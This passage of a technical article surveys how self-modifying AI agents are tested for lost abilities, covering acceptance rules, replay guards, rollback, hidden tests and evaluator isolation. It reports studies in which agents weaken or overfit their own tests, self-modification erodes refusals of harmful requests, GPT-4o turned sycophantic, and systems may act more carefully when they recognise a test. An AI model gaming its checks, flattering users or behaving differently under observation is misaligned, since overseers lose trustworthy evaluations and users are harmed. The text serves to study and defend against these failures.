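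Hamm and Zhang therefore also tested a practical version with 100 tasks per category and a much smaller τ, so the formal guarantee no longer held. They counted a category as lost if it fell more than 20 points below its starting score at any time. When edits that helped one category often hurt another, accepting any edit that raised the average lost a category in 40 to 98% of runs, depending on the simulated problem. Checking each category against the previous version still lost one in 20 to 58% of runs, while checking against either fixed reference lost one in less than 1%. However, the starting-score rule gained 13 to 20 points less than accepting any edit that raised the average.

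They also had a small language model, Qwen3-4B, rewrite its own prompt for six kinds of puzzle, with 15 runs of 50 decisions under each rule:

| Rule | Gain in average (points) | Runs that lost a category at some point | Runs with the loss still present at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any higher average | 44 | 7 | 0 |
| Higher average by a set margin | 40 | 6 | 0 |
| Margin, and categories compared with the previous version | 34 | 0 | 0 |
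| Margin, and categories compared with the start | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| Margin, and categories compared with their best scores | 34 | 0 | 0 |

In one run, the average score rose from 39% to 61% while the geometry score fell from 29% to 8%. Later edits repaired all 13 losses, so comparing only the first and last prompts would have missed them, although anyone using the system in between would have noticed. Each run had only about four accepted edits, too few for small losses to add up, which explains why the comparison with the previous version did as well as the others. Hamm and Zhang also chose puzzles with strong conflicts, so losses may be rarer elsewhere.

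### A guard that replays every stored case

TAME judges categories by their averages, but a system can also check saved cases one by one. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, describe an agent that writes itself a new rule after a failure. A separate program decides whether the rule becomes permanent:

1. It replays up to three earlier sessions with the same kind of failure, and up to two sessions that contain behaviour worth protecting.
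2. It rejects the rule if any measured score in any of these sessions falls by 0.05 or more, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. It keeps the rule if nothing has fallen that far and the score that prompted the rule improves by at least 0.05 in at least one failed session.

In 16 runs with four models, these replays led to 383 rejections. In 211 of them (55%), the rule had improved the original failure but harmed something that used to work. A system that checked only whether the failure was fixed would have kept all 211. Some of the harm was probably chance, because the test checks several scores per session and counts a drop in any one as harm. But two protected sessions can reveal only a small part of the real damage. Replay was impossible on Terminal-Bench, so the program judged each rule by the next three sessions, without any protected cases, and rejected no rules.

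Rules that pass this test individually may not be safe together, so a second check, the guard, replays every stored case with all the current rules in force. The guard fails if any case drops by 0.05 or more on any score, even if other scores improve. It works like a fixed reference for the stored cases.

The guard still missed a decline. On one benchmark of everyday computer tasks, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna began 1.7 points ahead of the same agent without the system. It was 1.6 points behind by the last quarter of the run, as its rules grew from an average of 13 to 70. Tayebati and colleagues give three reasons why the guard could not have detected this:

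- It replays only sessions saved after a failure, while the decline affected the full range of tasks.
- The loss was spread thinly, and the guard reacts only to a drop of 0.05 in a single case.
- If the long list of rules was distracting the agent, replaying an old session may not have recreated the distraction.

Average task scores were higher with the system in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the differences were statistically significant. No run kept all the rules without testing them first, so the results do not show how much of the benefit came from rejecting rules. The system also cost 72% more and took 1.7 to 7 times as long, mostly because the agent had to wait for scoring after each turn.

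### A guarantee for the average of a fixed suite

If the goal is only to keep the average from falling, the mathematics is simpler. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, prove a result for a fixed suite made up of tasks the current version tends to fail and tasks it tends to pass. Let w be the share of failing tasks, L the average improvement on them, and D the average size of the change on the passing tasks, counting rises and falls alike. Then

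change in the suite's average ≥ wL − (1 − w)D.

The proof splits the suite's average into failing and passing tasks and assumes that every change on the passing tasks is a loss. For example, a suite might have 40 failing and 60 passing tasks. If scores rise by an average of 20 points on the failing tasks and change by an average of 10 points, up or down, on the passing tasks, the suite's average must rise by at least 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 10 = 2 points.

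Since an engineer only has estimates of L and D, the theorem adds a safety margin. If the rule allows an estimated D of at most δ, and the estimates of L and D can be off by ε_L and ε_D, then the estimated L must exceed

ε_L + ((1 − w)/w)(δ + ε_D).

If δ is five points and each error is three points, the failing tasks must improve by more than 3 + 1.5 × 8 = 15 points.

This guarantee does not cover individual capabilities. Suppose the agent passes three calendar tasks, and an edit makes it fail all three while fixing four of the 40 failing tasks. D is 3/60, or five points, and L is 4/40, or ten points. The average rises by one point, as the formula guarantees, but the agent can no longer use a calendar. In general, the agent can lose every task in a group if the group's share of the passing tasks is no larger than δ. Cai and colleagues describe a stricter condition that limits the average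 change among the worst-affected tasks. When set to the worst 5%, it protects every group that makes up at least 5% of the passing tasks, but measuring it can take about 20 times as much data.

### The case against strict rules

A strict rule also rejects good edits. Because Cai and colleagues' rule treats the whole allowance δ as a possible loss, an agent that keeps improving eventually has too little room left to prove another improvement. In their main analysis, with an allowance of 10 points and a combined measurement error of 4, the rule cannot approve any edit to an agent that already solves more than about 87% of its tasks. Cai and colleagues propose an alternative rule that subtracts only the losses it measures. This removes the ceiling, but confirming small gains still takes a lot of testing.

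In another experiment, an agent wrote 288 edits to its harness for data-science problems. In three fresh runs per task, about a third of the edits appeared to meet the improvement target without changing too much elsewhere. The original validation, with 48 tasks, had approved two edits. Some of the rejected edits probably met the target by chance, but for at least one, the fresh runs supported a real gain of more than five points.

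Wang and colleagues tested a stricter acceptance rule on versions of their sixteen modified agents. They pooled four versions of each agent: the starting one, the final one, the last candidate and one from partway through. They applied the method's original acceptance rule to each pool, then a constrained rule that required a higher average and capped the average loss per task at 0.05. They used eight runs on separate tasks to identify the best version in each pool. The original rules kept the best version in 15 pools, while the constrained rule kept it in only six.

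However, the original rules could easily keep the best version, because three of the four methods accept every version that completes its evaluation. Wang and colleagues therefore also calculated a size-normalised score, which is the chance of picking the best version at random from the retained set. The score is 1/N if the N retained versions include the best one, and 0 otherwise.

| Setting | Original rules | Constrained rule |
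|---|---|---|
| Banking, MiniSWE | 31.3% | 25.0% |
| Banking, Codex | 18.8% | 25.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2, MiniSWE | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2, Codex | 43.8% | 50.0% |

Averaged over the four settings, the two are almost equal, at 30% and 28%. But the constrained rule's higher scores with Codex came from pools in which the starting agent was the best version, where a rule that rejected every edit would have scored perfectly. In the 13 pools where a modified version was best, the original rules kept it 12 times and the constrained rule three times.

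Random variation probably explains many of those rejections. The constrained rule estimated each task's pass rate from only two runs. If an unchanged agent passes a task half the time, comparing one pair of runs with another will show an average loss of 0.19 on that task when gains are counted as zero. If more than about 27% of the tasks are like this, the agent's expected measured loss across all tasks will exceed the 0.05 cap, even though the agent hasn't changed. The experiment is therefore a better argument against setting a tight limit on noisy measurements than against limiting losses at all.

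Audit-Guided Evolution, the fifth method that Wang and colleagues built, considers losses only when breaking ties between parents and does not cap them. A new version must score higher than its parent, or equally well at a lower cost. As a precaution, before the test the agent must state what behaviour it wants to change, what it should preserve and which other parts depend on the edit. The final agents lost fewer tasks than those from A-Evolve, the method it revises, in three settings and the same number in the fourth. Wang and colleagues introduced all the revisions together, so they cannot say which one helped.

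Statistical tests can also be too strict. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for sorting questions, sorting bank customers' messages and solving maths problems. In each round, the model wrote four candidates and the loop scored them on a fixed set of tasks. With 16 tasks in the set, choosing a candidate on one half and confirming it on the other ended 1.6 points below keeping the highest scorer. A rule calibrated on earlier trial runs ended 2.1 points below. These differences were not significant, but neither rule helped. McNemar's test ended 7.4 points behind on question sorting with the smaller model and 12.3 points behind with the larger one. With 16 tasks, it can accept an edit only if the edit gains at least five tasks, a 31-point improvement.

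Keeping only the highest-scoring version may also reject better ones. The best of several noisy scores is usually partly luck, an effect known as the winner's curse. If a version with a true accuracy of 60% scores 70% on the fixed set, a later candidate must beat 70% on the same tasks, so a slightly better one will often fail. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in, though their experiments do not isolate it.

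*SAGE* reports the opposite result, but its statistical rule helped most on the two benchmarks where the simple rule caused the most regressions, so there were many to prevent. In Hu and Tang's loops, most of the improvement came from the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, which a strict test might have rejected. Their tests also had only 16 or 64 tasks. Both results may be right for their own settings, but neither shows whether tests preserve particular abilities, because a final score does not show how many tasks the system used to solve and now fails.

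Hu and Tang show that the selection score is a poor measure of progress. With simple selection on 16 tasks, the reported final accuracies were 13 to 20 points above the true ones. They recommend testing the starting and current versions on 64 tasks not used for selection. This adds about a tenth to the resources needed for testing candidates and removes the average bias, but a single estimate is still off by about six points.

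A repair loop, as in Self-Regression-Test, makes a strict rule less costly, because an edit that fails a few tests gets another chance.

### Keeping rejected versions in an archive

A system can avoid much of this dilemma by keeping an archive of versions to build on, as Hyperagents does, and applying a strict rule only to the version people use. If an edit improves code repair but breaks the calendar, it never reaches users, but later rounds can still start from it. TAME permits this because its guarantee covers only deployed versions.

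Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, give a reason to keep low-scoring versions. They found that a coding agent's own score is a weak guide to how good its descendants will be. Their system stores every version in a tree and judges each one by the combined results of itself and all its descendants:

estimated potential = successes / (successes + failures).

Suppose version A passes 12 of 20 tests and its two children pass 6 and 5. Version B passes only 9, but its children pass 13 and 14. A's branch has 23 successes in 60 tests, or 38%, and B's has 36, or 60%, so the system will usually extend B. The choice is still partly random, because an untested branch may turn out well. On two coding benchmarks, this approach found better agents than two earlier systems did and used less computing time.

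Wang and colleagues also made three modified copies of each of the four methods' final agents. The highest-scoring agent did not produce the largest average improvement in any of the four settings. Three copies per agent is a small sample, but the result is another reason not to discard a version just because its current score is low.

### Finding the edit that caused a loss

When a deployed version turns out to have lost an ability, an engineer should usually restore an earlier version first and look for the cause afterwards. If the latest round contained several edits, the engineer can find the cause by adding each one separately to the old version, unless the edits affect one another.

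Wang and colleagues split some of their modified agents into two parts and tested each part separately. On banking tasks with MiniSWE, the starting agent had a pass rate of 27.4%. Adding only the new tool interface that Hyperagents had written raised it to 34.4%, and adding only the new strategy raised it to 32.0%. The complete version scored 32.6%, less than the interface alone, so the parts interfered with each other. On Terminal-Bench 2 with Codex, the starting agent scored 69.9%. Each part alone lowered the score, to 69.1% and 68.0%, but together they raised it to 72.6%. An engineer who tested only single edits might have removed both. It also helps to test the new version with each edit removed in turn and the rest left in place.

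If the loss could have happened at any time in a long history, bisection saves a lot of testing. The engineer tests the version halfway between the last one known to work and the first one known to fail. If it works, the cause lies in the later half of that range, and otherwise in the earlier half. Each test halves the number of edits that could be the cause, so finding one edit among 64 takes six tests. In an archive that branches, the engineer searches only the line of ancestors that leads to the faulty version.

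Random variation in test results can send the search the wrong way. Suppose an edit lowered a task's pass rate from 90% to 30%, and the engineer runs the task once on each of the six versions the search tests. The chance of judging all six correctly is 0.9⁶, or 53%, if they all predate the edit, and 0.7⁶, or 12%, if they are all faulty. Running the task eight times on each version, and calling a version faulty if it succeeds fewer than six times, raises these figures to 79% and 93% but takes 48 runs instead of six.

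Bisection also depends on the ability having disappeared in one step and stayed lost. If 20 edits each lowered the score by one point, the search will identify whichever edit took it below the engineer's threshold, and undoing that edit will recover only one point. If the ability came and went several times, the search may find an old fault that a later edit already repaired. Before concluding that an edit caused the loss, the engineer should remove it from the current version and check that the ability returns.

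### Why reverting a file may not restore behaviour

Undoing an edit to a prompt can be as simple as restoring the old text. Other edits lead to changes outside the edited file. An agent that modified its memory code may have rewritten hundreds of notes in the new format, and an agent that installed a tool may have changed settings or started a background process. Restoring the old code does not reverse these changes.

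*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a language model fails to write a program that reliably undoes its own edit. The model was given 600 tasks that each required an edit to an agent's harness and a program to undo it. The edits worked in 478 cases, but 197 of those (41%) failed a recovery test, which applied the edit to many different starting states, ran the undo program, and checked whether each state was the same as before.

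Simple undo instructions fail because the right action depends on the state before the edit. Suppose an edit sets a time limit to 60 seconds. If the limit was 30 before, the undo program must restore 30, which it can do only if something recorded the old value. If there was no limit, the program must delete the setting. An edit that inserts a filter at the front of a chain moves all the other filters, so the undo program must restore their positions. If the edit also changed something else, the program should reverse the steps from last to first.

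The model repaired none of the 197 failed undo programs when it could use only basic commands for settings, prompts, tools and routing. It repaired 180 when it also had commands for files, processing chains, event handlers and network connections. Most of the failures therefore came from missing commands rather than poor reasoning about the edit. An engineer can prevent many of them by giving each part of the system a reliable way to save and restore its state before letting the agent modify it.

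Saving a copy of the affected state before each edit worked better than writing undo programs. Sah and colleagues compared the two on 300 cases in which the agent made another change before the undo:

| Where the later change was made | Saved copies | Undo programs |
|---|---|---|
| In a different part of the system | 300 of 300 | 243 of 300 |
| In the same part | 159 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

Both methods performed poorly when the two changes overlapped, because undoing the first can disturb the second. An engineer then has to either restore a complete earlier version, which also removes every later gain, or write a new edit that repairs the fault. Either way, they should rerun the regression suite on the result, because a saved version may already contain an older error.

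These experiments covered only state inside a test environment. Restoring a saved copy cannot recall emails the modified agent sent or reverse payments it made while in use, so the engineer has to correct those effects separately.

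## What a passing regression suite leaves undetected

An engineer can undo a harmful edit only after noticing the harm, and a system can pass every test in its regression suite after losing an important ability. Nobody may have written a test for that ability, or the conditions of real use may no longer match those in the tests. A system that modifies itself can also adapt to its tests or, if it has access to them, change them.

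### Abilities that no test covers

Tayebati and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot detect a regression in behaviour that its stored sessions never exercised. Any suite has this limit, because its tests come from problems that somebody saved or thought of. Even the coverage bound applies only to known behaviour, since an ability that nobody has tried is missing from both the suite and the total.

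Losses of this kind often come to light only when people use the new version. One well-documented case involved an update made by people rather than by the model itself. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

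OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the release:

| Check | What it covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not block the release |
| Expert testers | How the model felt to use | Some found it slightly off |
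| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks specifically measured sycophancy. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

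By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and decided that behaviour problems could block a launch even when the measurements looked good. It also promised to give testers' impressions more weight and to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

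A new sycophancy test protects only against the fault that prompted it. To find losses nobody has thought of, an engineer can run the old and new versions on a random sample of recent requests and read the answers that differ most. This doesn't require known correct answers. If one kind of request makes up 1% of use, a sample of 300 will include at least one example about 95% of the time. At 0.1% of use, the chance falls to about 26%, so rare but important abilities need their own tests.

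A test with a time limit can miss an ability it was designed to measure if the system is too slow. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that every edit in a series can raise a system's score under a time limit while the number of tasks it could solve with unlimited time falls. Suppose an agent can solve 20 tasks, all too slowly to pass. Each edit makes one of them fast enough and removes the agent's ability to solve another of the slow ones. After ten edits, the score has risen from 0 to 10, but the agent can solve only those 10 tasks. A regression suite would accept every edit, because no task that used to pass has started to fail. Rerunning some tasks with a longer limit would reveal the loss.

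### Refusals and other safety behaviour

A suite of solved tasks may contain no requests that the system correctly refused. Self-modification usually rewards completing tasks, which can make the system more willing to complete harmful ones.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect after changes to weights, memory, tools and workflows. In the memory experiment, a coding agent spent three rounds on ordinary software repairs and saved the strategies it had learned. With those strategies in its prompt and its weights unchanged, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4% before the repairs, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

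In the workflow experiment, a system called AFlow spent 20 rounds improving its workflow for harmless programming problems, and its refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The final workflow looked innocuous because it only generated three answers and combined them, but the combining step favoured detailed answers and in one case selected working malicious code over a harmless simulation. In the tool experiments, agents created or reused tools unsafely in about two thirds of the test cases. These experiments had no earlier score to compare with, so they don't measure a loss.

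Safety declined at different speeds depending on which part of the system changed. When models trained on tasks they had generated themselves, safety fell gradually over 200 steps. A simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily until round 60, when its unsafe responses suddenly increased. It had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. This result is based on only ten test questions, but it suggests that a safety test result can become outdated after an agent stores a single new memory.

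The fixes Shao and colleagues tried helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references instead of rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. A safety reminder in AFlow's combining step raised the rate from 5.6% to 13.1%.

In later work on more models, *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models memories drawn only from harmless tasks. Every model then carried out more harmful requests on all three benchmarks. With GPT-4o, for example, the share rose from 37% to 50% on one set of web tasks and from 21% to 29% on household tasks. To find the cause, they compared the memories with extra instructions of the same length on the web tasks. GPT-4o carried out 51% of the harmful requests with the memories and 38% with the instructions, so the content of the memories was responsible, and a longer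 prompt alone had little effect.

But some of this increase reflects greater competence. Zhao and colleagues examined cases in which memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In 18 to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the memories had mainly helped the agent write valid commands, so it could finish a harmful task that it had previously tried and failed to complete. An engineer should therefore record refusals and completed harmful tasks separately.

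Training can weaken refusals too. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) tested two self-training methods on three small models, which initially refused 96 to 99% of harmful requests. After 500 steps, the models refused about 70 to 75%, with most of the drop in the first 200 steps. Liu, Fu and Ho propose identifying the internal features that drive refusals, less than 2% of the total, and penalising changes to them during training. They report that this preserves more safety than rewarding safe answers, with little loss of capability.

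*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested personal assistants with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar and finances. Assistants that had modified themselves completed 47.2% of later tasks, compared with 35.7% for unmodified ones. They also behaved unsafely on 43.9% of the tests, while the unmodified assistants never did. One self-modified assistant had written a tool that removed private details only on request, though it should have removed them by default.

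Unmodified assistants showed no failures partly because the researchers searched for tests that the unmodified assistant handled safely and the modified one did not. Across all 3,435 attempts with each type, including tests later discarded, modified assistants failed 32% of the time and unmodified ones 24%. Even this eight-point gap may be inflated, since the search kept revising tests to make only the modified assistant fail. Self-modification still seems to have done harm here, but much less than the headline figures suggest.

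To detect such losses, an engineer can add harmful requests to the suite and count a refusal as a pass. The suite also needs harmless requests that sound dangerous, or an agent that refuses everything would pass. Zhao and colleagues found that memories of earlier refusals reduced unsafe behaviour but also led agents to refuse harmless tasks. Monitoring an agent's written reasoning also provides some protection. Das and colleagues' monitor stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs (71%) and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It stopped only 55% of the harmful outputs caused by modified tools or skills. In those cases, the fault can be in the code and not appear in the reasoning.

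### Conditions that change after the tests were written

Most regression tests restore the environment in which the system first solved the problem. If a website or a company rule later changes, the system can fail in use while every old test still passes. Someone has to notice these failures during operation, and engineers sometimes ask an agent to write its own checks for them.

In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) tested how well such checks work. Agents wrote programs for five tasks and improved them over several rounds. The tasks were the arcade games Seaquest and Kangaroo, the survival game Craftax, managing the capacity of an online service, and compiling daily reports in a set of applications called AppWorld. For some programs, the researchers asked the agent to state what each rule relied on and to write a check for it. They then froze the programs and changed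 their environments in ways that still left the tasks possible. They counted a failure when a program kept less than half of its original performance.

They compared the agents' checks with two outside detectors. The outcome rule raises an alarm when successes fall below half their normal level. The general monitor learns the usual range of many recorded quantities from 20 normal runs and raises an alarm when they leave it. The table gives the results for programs written by Codex:

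| Task | Failures | Missed by the agent's checks | Missed by the outcome rule | Missed by the general monitor | General monitor's alarms when a changed program still worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 168 | 52% | 7% | 5% | 69% |
| Kangaroo | 22 | 55% | 9% | 18% | 58% |
| Online service | 25 | 64% | 8% | 0% | 52% |
| AppWorld | 28 | 89% | Not available | 61% | 40% |
| Craftax | 8 | 0% | 25% | 0% | 100% |

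The agents' checks missed at least half of the failures in four of the five tasks, while the general monitor caught most of them in Seaquest, Kangaroo and the online service. But the monitor also reacted to harmless changes, and in Craftax it raised alarms on 68% of days when nothing had changed. In the three tasks where the monitor caught most failures, the outcome rule detected them nearly as well and gave far fewer needless alarms. However, the rule needs a visible outcome, and an AppWorld program has no way to check whether its report is correct.

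In Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers. One program checked that the number of divers on board rose by one when the submarine reached a diver. When the researchers made divers swim away, the submarine never reached one, so the check never ran and rescues fell to zero without an alarm. Adding checks on 32 randomly chosen recorded quantities reduced the share of missed failures in Seaquest from about half to 4%. The agents had mostly checked too little of what the program recorded.

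When asked, Codex could repair most of these failures, even without being told what had changed. It fixed 69 of 77 failures that had raised no alarm in Seaquest, and all 92 in the online service and AppWorld. In replays of ten-day Seaquest runs, programs that failed and got no repair achieved 35% of their normal total. Calling for repairs when the agent's checks raised an alarm increased this to 46%, and using the general monitor increased it to 81%.

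Codex also missed far fewer failures when its instructions explained that only a failed check would call it back. The share it missed fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld. Three open models given the same explanation in AppWorld still missed 84% to 100% of failures.

The exact miss rates are uncertain because there were few programs and few kinds of change. Five changes caused 187 of the 295 Seaquest failures, and the miss rate is clearly above half only in AppWorld. The advantage of watching outcomes is better supported. An engineer can start with the outcome rule where success is visible, and otherwise send a sample of live results to a person or compare answers from independent sources, as Codex's AppWorld checks did after the explanation.

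### Edits that fit the tests

When a system reuses the same tests for many rounds, its edits can overfit them. Fresh tests in every round would stop later edits from adapting to earlier results, but as Sun and colleagues point out, a useless edit could still pass by luck.

The resulting error can be small when the evaluation set is large. In their forest-classification experiment, choosing the highest scorer on 2,000 examples overstated the final improvement by 0.43 percentage points, when the real improvement was 7.04. With 10,000 examples, the overstatement was 0.15 points. Agent suites are usually much smaller, so the error can be far larger, as it was in Hu and Tang's loops.

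An agent that has adapted to its tests scores higher on the tests that guide its edits than on tests it never sees. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that splits its suite once at the start. The component that writes edits sees only the training cases, and the system takes only an overall pass rate from the hidden ones. In a suite of 100 cases, one round of improvements raised the score by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 hidden ones. The paper treats this as evidence that the improvement was general. The result is encouraging, but 10.5 points on 19 cases is a net gain of only two cases. The other suites had just four to eight hidden cases, enough to detect only gross failures.

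Hidden tests help because an agent can't tailor an edit to a case it has never seen. They gradually lose this advantage, because each decision to keep or reject an edit reveals a little about them. Replacing them regularly limits how much any one test can reveal. If an engineer keeps 40 hidden tests and replaces the oldest ten after every 25 edits, each test influences at most 100 decisions. The retired tests can join the visible suite, where they can still detect the loss of old abilities.

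Adding tests to a regression suite makes scores from different periods hard to compare, so the engineer should run the new tests on both the current version and a saved older one. If the older version passes a new test that the current one repeatedly fails, the system has probably lost an ability that no earlier test covered.

### Why the evaluator must be out of reach

Even when some tests are hidden, a system that can rewrite the others or change how they are scored can raise its score by making the tests easier. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because an agent that misunderstands a task may write the same mistake into both its code and its tests.

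In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) let seven models rewrite both a game-playing program and its tests for ten rounds in each of five Atari games. They measured real performance separately, in hidden games. In all 35 combinations of model and game, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on its own tests, yet 15 of the programs played worse than random moves. Many had probably never learned a useful strategy, but some had learned one and lost it. In Breakout, one program's real score reached 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while passing nearly all of its own tests throughout. The hidden games also had slightly different rules, such as repeated actions, which explains part of the gap between test scores and real performance.

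For four of six models, forbidding the agent to weaken its tests led to lower final scores in Breakout than no protection did. An agent can add stricter tests and still choose situations that do not represent the real game.

Guo and colleagues also give a general limit for any acceptance rule that uses only evidence visible to the agent:

share of harmless edits rejected + share of harmful edits accepted ≥ 1 − d,

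where d measures how well the evidence separates the two kinds of edit. It is the largest difference in how often any possible result occurs after harmless edits and after harmful ones. Suppose the only evidence is whether the agent's tests pass, which happens for 95% of harmless edits and 90% of harmful ones. Then d is 0.05, and the two error rates must add up to at least 95%. Accepting every edit that passes would reject 5% of the harmless edits and accept 90% of the harmful ones. Analysing the same results more cleverly cannot beat this limit, so the engineer needs evidence that distinguishes the edits better.

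To detect lost capabilities, SEAL plays the old and new programs on a fixed set of hidden games. If the new program is clearly worse, SEAL rejects it and restores the old program along with its tests. It tells the agent only whether the edit passed. In Breakout, SEAL raised the average final score for all six models. Revealing the hidden scores to the agent lowered the average for five of them and left the sixth unchanged.

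The benefit of the outside check is less certain. In a smaller comparison that gave each method the same number of edits, the average score was 7.7 without protection and 15.4 with SEAL. A rule based on the agent's own tests, which also restored the old version after a rejection, reached 13.9, so much of the improvement may come from restoring old versions. An outside check can also be wrong, as when SEAL accepted an edit that raised the hidden score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered real performance from 17.6 to 13.8.

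Besides the test files, an evaluator includes the expected answers, the scoring program, the time limits, the logs and the acceptance rule, and a system could raise its score by changing any of these. Tayebati and colleagues keep the evaluator, the acceptance check, the stored cases and the record of accepted rules outside what their agent can edit. They assume the agent does not try to get around these restrictions, and do not defend against one that manipulates the evaluator or saves changes elsewhere. For stronger protection, an engineer can run the evaluator on a separate machine that the agent cannot write to.

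The agent may still propose new tests, but someone else should approve them and any changes to the scoring. Pu and colleagues point out that a grader can become more lenient while the system's abilities stay the same. Rescoring older versions under the new criteria shows whether an apparent improvement comes from the system or the grader.

Even a protected evaluator can give a false result if the system can recognise a test. Invented names, an unusually tidy set of files or a missing internet connection might reveal that a task is artificial. A system that is careful only in such conditions can pass the whole suite and then be less careful in use. It may have learned different habits on tasks that look like tests, without any plan to deceive.

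Engineers can make tests harder for the system to recognise by basing them on real requests and providing the same tools and data formats as in normal use. They can also compare its behaviour in tests with ordinary logs. For example, if an agent asks permission before 99% of file deletions in tests but only 80% in use, the engineer should investigate. The gap may exist because the real requests differ from the test requests, so the engineer should next copy some real requests into a safe environment and run the agent on them again.
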